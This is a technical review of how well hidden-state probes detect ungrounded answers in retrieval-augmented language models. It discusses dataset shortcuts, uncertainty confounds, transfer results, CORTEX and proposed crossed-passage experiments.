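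A probe won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because the dataset contains one. On HaluEval, for example, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96, while SAPLMA had only 0.54.

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval prompts, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute most of the original score to the way the dataset was built. This explanation is plausible, but the new answers also contained different errors and needed new labels, so the experiment changed more than the wording.

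RAGTruth avoids this problem because the same models wrote its grounded and ungrounded answers. It may still contain wording shortcuts, such as the phrases models typically use when a Yelp field is empty.

### Questions and prompt formats

A probe can also score well by recognizing prompts that are likely to produce hallucinations. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*, presented at ICLR 2026, argues that the reported performance of hallucination detectors reflects both the model's awareness of its own internal information and information available from the question alone. The paper introduces a measure of the question's contribution, Approximate Question-side Effect, that requires no human labelling. It concludes that existing detectors rely heavily on shortcuts in the question, which don't generalize to new domains or practical use.

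SQuAD 2.0 likely allows such a shortcut because some of its questions are unanswerable. Parchiev and colleagues trained an attention-pooling probe that, given only the question and passage, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.879. If Qwen3-4B invents answers mainly when the passage contains none, part of the 0.784 AUROC for detecting ungrounded answers could come from recognizing unanswerable questions.

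Prompt format can have a similar effect. In HalluRAG, Ridder and Schilling chose one of three prompt templates at random for each question. Llama 2 7B's rate of ungrounded sentences was between 32% and 40% with one template and about 16% with another. If half the sentences came from a template with a 36% rate and half from one with a 16% rate, a probe that recognized only the template would have an AUROC of 0.63. Ridder and Schilling oversampled some examples to correct for imbalances between prompt settings, which may have weakened this cue.

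Comparing several answers to the same prompt by the same model would remove all these cues. RAGTruth has only one answer per model and prompt, so this comparison would require a new dataset with, for example, ten sampled answers to each prompt.

Finding the unsupported words inside an answer is another strong test, because task, generator, prompt and total length are the same for every token in it. On restaurant descriptions, the best probe by CH-Wang and colleagues had a span F1 of 0.56. About 7% of the text was marked as unsupported, and 54% of the descriptions contained an error. Flagging every word in the faulty descriptions, and nothing else, would give a precision of about 13% and an F1 of about 0.23, so the probe must have located many of the errors. It could still have used word identity or position, which vary within an answer.

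### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe may also score well because it has enough capacity to memorize its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled 1 and "table" always 0. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label.

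A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means the probe can learn the real labels but not arbitrary ones. For grounding, token-level probes could be trained on the same answers with a random label assigned to each word. High accuracy on those labels would suggest that the probe could also have memorized which words annotators often marked.

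When Lee and colleagues shuffled the labels between examples, their probe had an AUROC of 0.500, with a variation of 0.003. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the same test on DRIFT with TruthfulQA and found an average of 0.502. These chance-level results show that the evaluations don't leak test labels. They can't rule out shortcuts, because shuffling also removes the relation between the labels and any shortcut.

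Researchers could measure the shortcuts by shuffling RAGTruth's training labels only among answers to the same task by the same generator, then training a probe on the shuffled labels and testing it on the real ones. Shuffling this way would preserve each group's error rate but remove any information about which answers in the group were ungrounded. If the probe scored close to 0.85, the score obtainable from task and generator alone, the shortcut would be easy to learn from the hidden states. Any advantage of an ordinary probe over this one would have to come from something other than the shortcut.

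Lee and colleagues offer several other arguments that their signal is more than an artifact. They found it in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but all three were given the same answers and would encode the same differences in style. Their intervention on Qwen2.5 7B is more persuasive. Strengthening the probe's main direction in the hidden states made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing the direction made it more truthful. TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so this result concerns truth rather than grounding.

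### Transfer to other tasks

Testing a probe on a new task gives evidence about what it learned, because a shortcut specific to the training data should stop working while a general sign of missing support should still work. CH-Wang and colleagues trained response-level probes on one or two tasks and tested them on another, always with the same amount of training data. The table shows their F1 scores, with random guessing at a tuned rate in the last column.

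| Tested on | Trained on news summaries | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurant descriptions | Trained on both other tasks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In one paper, probes trained on other tasks did almost as well on news summaries as a probe trained on summaries, and much better than guessing. They barely beat guessing on dialogue and never beat it on restaurant descriptions. The paper concludes that the probes don't generalize across tasks, but these results are more mixed.

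The score of 0.06 means the probe trained on summaries flagged hardly any faulty restaurant descriptions. As with the probes trained on synthetic errors, a misplaced threshold may partly explain this, since errors are about half as common in the summaries as in the descriptions.

### Transfer to other datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues found almost no transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD. With Llama 2 7B, their logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.514 on SQuAD after training on all of RAGTruth's tasks, and SAPLMA had 0.552. The logistic probe had 0.686 when trained on SQuAD itself. A probe that had mostly learned to recognize data-to-text prompts would fail this way, since SQuAD has none. But logistic probes trained on a single RAGTruth task also had AUROCs of only 0.507 to 0.542 on SQuAD, so this shortcut can't be the only cause.

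The labels also differ, since people marked unsupported spans in RAGTruth, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A probe that had learned to detect missing support could still lose accuracy because the two sets of labels measure different things.

Rathmayr and colleagues found better transfer from RAGTruth to HaluEval. AUROC ranged across observers from 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summarization. They trained on answers by six generators, averaged over all the answer's tokens and limited the probe's capacity. Any of these choices may explain the difference from the SQuAD result.

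For three of the four observers, the question-answering score was higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth itself. This suggests that HaluEval's errors are easier to detect, perhaps partly because both datasets contain the same shortcut. Answer length is one candidate, since it predicts ungrounded answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part. If HaluEval's hallucinated answers are also longer than its correct ones, a probe that responds to length would do well on both datasets. Repeating the length control on HaluEval would test this.

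The probes' AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval summarization. This drop is harder to explain by an unfamiliar task, because RAGTruth also contains news summaries. Ridder and Schilling likewise report limited generalization for probes trained on HalluRAG, and Rathmayr and colleagues describe that result as a sharp drop across datasets.

### Shortcuts or several kinds of error

Poor transfer has at least two possible explanations. The probes may have learned shortcuts that exist only in their training data. Or different kinds of error may affect the hidden states differently, so a probe trained on invented details, for example, may miss contradictions. In that case, a probe could detect real errors in its own dataset and still fail on other datasets.

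Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation. They compared the mean-shift directions of their three datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The absolute similarity between datasets averaged 0.12, which is nearly perpendicular but higher than the value of about 0.013 expected for two random directions. When they split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories, the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85. They infer that the differences between datasets mostly reflect different types of hallucination.

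This comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Both halves of TruthfulQA come from the same source and would share any difference in style between its correct and incorrect answers. Probes that relied on such a difference would also produce high similarity within TruthfulQA and low similarity to other datasets.

The individual pairs are slight evidence against the error-type explanation. If the type of error determined the direction, the two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, should have the most similar directions. But their similarity was the lowest of the three pairs in every model, between 0.075 and 0.098.

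Training on a wider range of tasks could help distinguish the explanations. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks might make a probe learn any signal the errors share. Their probes trained on two tasks did no better than the better single-task probe, apart from a gain of 0.01 on news summaries, but two tasks may be too few.

A more direct experiment would vary the error type and the dataset separately. Researchers could train one probe on contradictions and another on invented details, both from the same dataset, then test each probe on both error types in that dataset and a second one. If the error types produce different patterns in the hidden states, the contradiction probe should find contradictions in the second dataset but miss invented details in the first. A probe that relied on shortcuts would find the invented details in the first dataset but miss the contradictions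 in the second. RAGTruth could serve as the first dataset because its annotators already marked which spans are conflicts and which are baseless information, so only the second dataset would need new labels.

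## Whether the score follows the documents or the model's uncertainty

A probe that ignored task, length and wording could still be measuring the model's uncertainty. When a model can't find a fact in the passages, it often has to guess, so uncertainty and missing support tend to occur together. A probe trained to find unsupported spans may learn to detect uncertainty instead, and would then miss errors the model generated with high confidence.

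### Four cases

The table gives an example of each combination of confidence and support.

| | The documents support the statement | The documents don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is confident** | It copies a date from the passage | It adds a well-known fact that the passage omits |
| **The model is uncertain** | It hesitates between two accurate phrasings | It guesses an age that the passage omits |

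A probe for missing support should give high scores in the right-hand column, and a probe for uncertainty should give high scores in the bottom row. Both would flag the guessed age and pass the copied date, so we can't tell them apart using a dataset made up mostly of such cases. Suppose the model is uncertain about 80% of ungrounded answers and 20% of grounded ones. A detector that responds only to uncertainty would then have an AUROC of 0.80, by the formula (1 + t − f) / 2 from the previous section, but it would flag none of the ungrounded answers the model is confident about.

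The most useful test case is a well-known fact that the retrieved passage omits. *RePCS* (2025) describes how such cases can arise when a powerful model answers from memorized training data and ignores the retrieved text or cites it only superficially. The model's uncertainty should then be low, so a probe should flag the statement only if it detects missing support.

A probe could also detect that the model is recalling a fact from memory, whether or not the passage contains that fact. Yeh and colleagues cite a growing line of work that attributes ungrounded answers to an imbalance between the use of context and internal knowledge. A probe that detects recall would correctly flag a well-known fact when the passage omits it. But it would also wrongly flag that fact when the passage states it, because the statement is then grounded even if the model recalled it from memory.

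### How well uncertainty predicts errors

In experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues, average log-probability, a simple confidence measure, had a response-level F1 of 0.64 on news summaries, compared with 0.43 for random guessing. On dialogue and restaurant descriptions, it beat guessing by only 0.02 and 0.01, while the best probe beat guessing by 0.15 and 0.19. They conclude that confidence is probably an important feature but perhaps not the only one.

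A response's average log-probability can hide uncertainty about a single word. In a 60-token response with an average of −0.30, replacing one typical word with a word of 5% probability lowers the average only to about −0.345. A pooling probe could detect that word, so a weak result for the average doesn't rule out that the probe relies on uncertainty. The sampling method may also have strengthened the link between uncertainty and errors. Llama sampled each word from its two most likely candidates, so some errors probably occurred because it picked the less likely one.

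Furumai and colleagues scored each token by −log p, which is high for unlikely tokens, and found no useful signal at the token level. AUROC was about 0.47 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.49 on HalluRAG. For whole answers, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 on RAGTruth and from 0.48 to 0.58 on HalluRAG.

These probabilities come from a model reading answers that other models wrote, so they measure how predictable the text was to the reading model, not how uncertain the writing model was. Most of an unsupported span may also be easy to predict. After an invented opening time, the next words are often routine, and unsupported but sensible advice may be predictable from the start. The SAPLMA probe had an AUROC of about 0.88 on the same RAGTruth tokens, so it can't have relied mainly on how predictable each word was to the reading model. It could still have learned where the writing models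 tend to be uncertain, since different models are probably uncertain in similar places.

Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of their RAGTruth comparison because another model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for the writer's. They measured the writer's own uncertainty on SQuAD 2.0, with answers by Qwen3-4B. One score was the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

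averaged over the answer, where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. This score had an AUROC of 0.674, and a combination of the best uncertainty scores had 0.690. The three probes had between 0.740 and 0.784.

Uncertainty thus predicts many of these errors, and the best probe adds 0.094. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled answers, while the uncertainty scores used labels only to choose and combine estimators, if at all. A classifier trained on the sequence of entropies might narrow the gap.

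The same experiments show that the hidden states contain information about the passage that is largely absent from uncertainty scores. The probe for unanswerable questions, described in the previous section, had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.578 for the combined uncertainty score. But uncertainty scores are designed for generated answers, and this task had no answer to score.

### Probes trained to predict uncertainty

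Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. It is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and taking the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten samples all give the same date in different words, the entropy is zero, and if they split evenly between two dates, it is log 2. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, so its training needs no grounding labels.

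Xiong and colleagues used answers and hidden states from two Llama 2 models to compare such a probe with SAPLMA, which trains on error labels. They also used Dolly, a set of answers to instructions that came with accurate reference documents. The reported accuracies suggest that Dolly has only about 100 answers per model.

| AUROC | RAGTruth, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 7B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
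| Perplexity | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.810 | 0.607 | 0.709 |
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.803 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.857 |

Perplexity is a rescaled average log-probability. The two models wrote different answers, but their scores for perplexity are identical to four decimal places, as are their scores for length-normalized entropy. For each measure, at least one model's column is probably wrong.

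The semantic entropy probe nearly tied with SAPLMA in three of the four columns, as one would expect if both detected uncertainty. But a rule based only on the task reaches 0.712 on the 7B model's RAGTruth answers, so both probes may just have detected business-data prompts. RAGLens was at least 0.087 ahead of both in every column, which suggests that the hidden states contain useful information that the other two probes did not extract.

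Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a much larger gap on HaluBench, where semantic entropy probes scored near chance and supervised probes reached 0.91. They write that methods without labels failed regardless of architecture, but they ran the full set of methods on only one of their twelve models. The text-only control on HaluBench suggests that wording may also explain part of the supervised probes' score.

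Hidden states can show whether a model is likely to know an answer. In *DRIFT* (a different method from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions without documents. Small neural networks predicted from the question's hidden states alone whether the answer would be correct. Their AUROC ranged from 0.712 to 0.873 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and was higher than semantic entropy's in eleven. Including the answer's hidden states raised the range to 0.759–0.940. Bhatnagar and colleagues picked the best layer for each combination, which may have inflated these scores slightly.

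Their detectors also worked on question sets they had not been trained on, mostly with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 using the question alone. If grounding probes mainly detect the same signal, they should transfer well too, but their transfer between tasks and datasets was often poor. This is some evidence against a purely uncertainty-based explanation, but it is limited because the four question sets resemble one another much more than news summaries resemble restaurant descriptions.

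None of these studies tests a grounding probe while holding constant the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. RAGTruth allows such a test because four of the six models that wrote its answers have public weights. Forced decoding with the original prompts would recover the probability each of these models gave to every token it wrote. Researchers could sort the tokens into ten groups by that probability and compute the probe's AUROC within each group, much as Rathmayr and colleagues did for length. A good score in the most confident group would show that the probe detects errors that uncertainty can't explain. Grouping by entropy as well would be stricter, since a model can be unsure and still write its most likely token.

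### Removing the documents

A probe that checks an answer against the documents should do much worse without them. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a paper at ICML 2026, tested this by passing finished answers through a model with three kinds of input:

- the answer alone;
- the question and the answer;
- the question, the retrieved context and the answer.

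On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe with the full input had an average precision of 0.97. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above baseline. If that percentage is

(AP from the answer alone − baseline) / (AP from the full input − baseline),

and half the answers are wrong, the baseline is 0.5 and the answer alone has an AP of about 0.88. The question and the documents together would then add only 0.09. Magata and Shimomura describe this as a mixed result, in which the probe is not purely an artifact.

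Each correct answer in these tests has a wrong counterpart. In a separate stress test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the question, context and correct answer, and wrote wrong answers of specified types. Using only the answer worked almost as well there as using the full input, perhaps because of the differences in style discussed in the previous section. On TruthfulQA, which has contrasting answers written by people and no retrieved context, using only the answer worked much less well, and adding the question helped modestly.

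Magata and Shimomura used two controls to check for leaks in the experimental setup. In one, they shuffled the labels, and in the other, they apparently replaced the answers with hashes, which keep no readable content. They conclude from these controls that the signal comes from the natural sequence of words in the answer.

The audit shows that a score of 0.97 on this kind of data is weak evidence that a probe compares the answer with the source. But the 80.6% is not the share of decisions the full probe makes without using the documents. An error may be recognizable both from its wording and by comparing it with the source, and a probe with access to both could use either. The full-input probe was also close to the maximum AP of 1, which left little room for the documents to improve the score.

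Besides style, an answer-only probe can use signals in the model's hidden states that a claim is false or that a statement is improbable. The audit therefore separates the part of the score that depends on the documents from the part that doesn't, but it can't separate the effects of wording from those of the model's uncertainty.

Style should matter less on RAGTruth, but even there, an off-the-shelf tool for comparing texts doesn't predict the labels well. Rathmayr and colleagues ran MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model built to judge whether a source supports a text, on the test answers. Its AUROC was 0.663 overall and between 0.490 and 0.605 within tasks, while answer length alone scored 0.664 overall. Their probes, which scored 0.879 to 0.894, either compare texts much better than MiniCheck or use other features learned from RAGTruth's labels. Training the same probes on the answers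 alone would show how much those features contribute.

### Subtracting the state without documents

CORTEX, by Furumai and colleagues, puts the comparison with the documents into the probe's input. It runs the same answer through an observer twice, once with the documents and once without, and subtracts the hidden states at each token:

Δ**h**ᵢ = **h**ᵢ(with documents) − **h**ᵢ(without documents).

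Both states come from the final layer. The documents should change the hidden state more, or more coherently, at grounded tokens than at ungrounded ones.

A token can also be grounded indirectly. If an answer first states a fact from the passage and then reasons from it, the later words may depend on the earlier sentence more than on the passage. CORTEX therefore adds a second vector,

**c**ᵢ = Δ**h**ᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Δ**h**ⱼ,

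where j runs over earlier answer tokens and αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. Suppose that, in one component, the documents change two tokens by 0.5 each. One token gives half its attention to an earlier word that the documents changed by 4, so its **c** is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The other attends only to words that the documents left unchanged, so its **c** is 0.5. Δ**h** alone can't distinguish the two tokens, but **c** can. A small neural network receives both vectors and outputs the score.

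The next table shows what each step added on RAGTruth's question-answering part with Qwen3-8B. The last step is the label-persistence smoothing described earlier.

| CORTEX version | Token-level AP | Token-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Δ**h** only | 0.473 | 0.907 |
| Δ**h** and **c** | 0.534 | 0.916 |
| Δ**h** and **c**, smoothed | 0.594 | 0.937 |

Before smoothing, SAPLMA had an AP of 0.418 and RAGLens 0.458 on the same data, so the difference vector alone was only slightly better than the best single-pass detector. In the next comparison, all three methods use the same smoothing.

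| AP after smoothing | RAGTruth: Llama | RAGTruth: Qwen | RAGTruth: Mistral | HalluRAG: Llama | HalluRAG: Qwen | HalluRAG: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.491 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| RAGLens | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.526 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.742 |
| CORTEX | 0.569 | 0.594 | 0.547 | 0.769 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

On RAGTruth, CORTEX scores 0.021 to 0.086 higher than the better of the two alternatives. On HalluRAG, RAGLens has a higher AP than CORTEX with two of the three observers. Comparing the two passes gives a moderate gain on the human-labelled data, but it requires a second pass through the observer.

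These results don't prove that CORTEX's score depends only on the documents. Subtraction removes what the two hidden states share, but the size of the change can still depend on the type of word. Documents may change the state at a name or number more than at "the", and a classifier could learn from that pattern which words tend to be ungrounded. As a control, training the same neural network on each state separately, and on the two side by side, would show what the subtraction contributes. Given both states, the network could compute the difference itself.

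CORTEX doesn't fully exclude uncertainty either, because Δ**h** comes from the final layer and so partly records how the documents changed the observer's next-token predictions. One published example, however, comes close to the case that best separates the two explanations. An answer contained sensible advice that its passages didn't support, and CORTEX gave the advice high scores. Furumai and colleagues suggest that the advice came from knowledge in the model's weights, but they didn't measure the model's confidence. A single example also can't show how often CORTEX catches such cases.

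### Invented details and contradictions

CH-Wang and colleagues' probes detected extrinsic errors (invented details) more easily than intrinsic ones (contradictions). An uncertainty detector should show this pattern, because a model that invents a detail has nothing in the source to settle the choice, while a model that misreads a passage may be confident in its mistake. A detector of missing support should find contradictions at least as easily as invented details, unless the contradictions are subtle.

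Other explanations are possible. Annotators marked extrinsic errors in 1.8 times as many responses, which gave the probes more examples to learn from and made F1 easier to raise. Invented details also tend to introduce words that don't occur in the source. But the pattern also held in the edited news summaries, where people had inserted both kinds of error. A language model's uncertainty while writing can't explain the difference there, though the observer's reaction to the text still could.

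In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) found the opposite pattern with a detector that compares the answer's hidden states with a representation of the documents. They took 400 supported examples from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, and made three altered versions of each example. One version contradicted the evidence, one replaced it with a passage on a similar topic, and one kept only weak or incomplete evidence. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, AUROC against the supported examples was 0.993 for contradictions, 0.976 for replaced passages and 0.855 for incomplete evidence. Contradictions were also the easiest to detect for every other model and on PubMedQA.

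AUROC doesn't depend on how common each error type is, so frequency can't explain this order. The contradictions may simply have been obvious. Many of the detector's mistakes on PubMedQA involved incomplete evidence that shared many words with the answer, which suggests it responded partly to overlap in wording or topic. Whether contradictions are harder to detect therefore depends on the detector and on how the errors were made, and the order alone doesn't show what a probe measures.

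### Changing the hidden states

Researchers can test whether the features a probe reads affect what the model writes by changing those features. Xiong and colleagues did this with individual features that RAGLens uses. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B tends to be active just before unsupported numbers or dates, for example at "of" in "at the age of". When the passage gave no age, the model wrote "30" with the feature set to −20, "25" at 0 and "an unspecified age" at +20. When a release date was missing, the same three settings produced "2016", "the future" and "an unspecified time frame".

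These results differ from the short description in the slides, where Xiong and colleagues write that the features play "a causal role in driving unfaithful generations". Strengthening this feature prevented the invented number, so it works more like a warning. In the paper, they likewise interpret it as a sign that the model is aware of a possible error.

The model's uncertainty could also explain the example. The change from 30 to 25 suggests that the model had no firm preference for either number, so the feature might indicate that the model didn't know the age. A feature that indicated missing support would be active at the same place, so a better test would use an age that the model knows well but the passage omits.

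A second feature, in Llama 2 13B, is active on wrong opening hours and ratings. Setting it to +20 made the model copy "0:00 - 0:00" from the source in one case and replace "Mondays" with "holidays" in another. The −20 and 0 settings gave identical outputs. The published edits cover two features and four sentence beginnings, without a comparison to random features. They show that such features can influence the output, but not how reliably they do so.

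The steering experiment by O'Neill and colleagues changed both the hallucination rate and the amount of repetition across many summaries. A direction that controlled how readily the model uses new wording, or one related to confidence, could have the same effects. Measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities before and after steering would show whether the intervention changed grounding while leaving confidence roughly constant.

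### Keeping the answer and changing the passage

A more direct test keeps the answer's wording fixed and changes only whether the passage supports it. Any change in the probe's score must then come from the passage.

Xiong and colleagues did this with only one feature, which detects ungrounded numbers, and one example from each RAGTruth task. In one example, the source said that eligibility for a medal had been renewed from January 1, and the answer added the year 2021. Adding 2021 to the source sharply reduced the feature's activation on that part of the answer, while adding 2023 left it high.

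In the question-answering example, which concerned candy temperatures, the passage gave 245 to 250 degrees for the "firm ball" stage, while the answer gave that range for the "soft ball" stage. Correcting the passage to match the answer lowered the activation. Simple word overlap can't explain the drop, because the passage already contained the range before the correction. But removing the passages entirely also lowered the activation, even though it left the claim without any support. The feature seems to detect a mismatch with a supplied passage more than missing support in general.

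The best existing evidence that hidden-state probes respond to the documents comes from larger-scale tests on synthetic dialogue and restaurant data by CH-Wang and colleagues. They altered only the sources, so the wording of the responses should reveal little about the label. Probes trained on Llama's own errors still had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94 on these data, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything.

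The altered sources could still reveal the label. Deleting restaurant attributes shortens the list, and a probe may have learned that Llama invents more when it is given few attributes. An observer would also find a response surprising if the source contradicted it, so these data don't separate missing support from the observer's surprise. Log-probability results for the synthetic responses would have allowed a comparison, but CH-Wang and colleagues don't report them.

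A crossed design would remove the remaining clues. Take two passages that differ only in a date, P₁ with 1912 and P₂ with 1921, and two answers, A₁ and A₂, with the same two dates. Each answer is grounded with one passage and ungrounded with the other. If s is the probe's score before the logistic function, its response to support is

D = [s(A₁, P₂) + s(A₂, P₁)] − [s(A₁, P₁) + s(A₂, P₂)].

Any score that is the sum of a contribution from the answer and one from the passage gives D = 0, because both brackets contain the same contributions. The effects of style, length, prompt type and signs of editing all cancel if they are additive in this way. A positive D means the probe's score depends on the combination of answer and passage.

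To separate support from uncertainty, the test also needs facts that the model can reliably state without a document. For example, a passage about the Eiffel Tower could include its opening year, 1889, or replace it with another detail of similar length, while the answer gives the year in both cases. The model should assign "1889" a high probability with either passage, which researchers can check directly. If the probe's score rises when the passage omits the year and that probability stays high, the probe is responding to missing support. If the score rises only for obscure facts, the probe is more likely to be responding to uncertainty. The experiment needs little annotation because the texts can be short and the labels follow from how they are constructed, but none of the studies discussed here has run it on a trained grounding probe.
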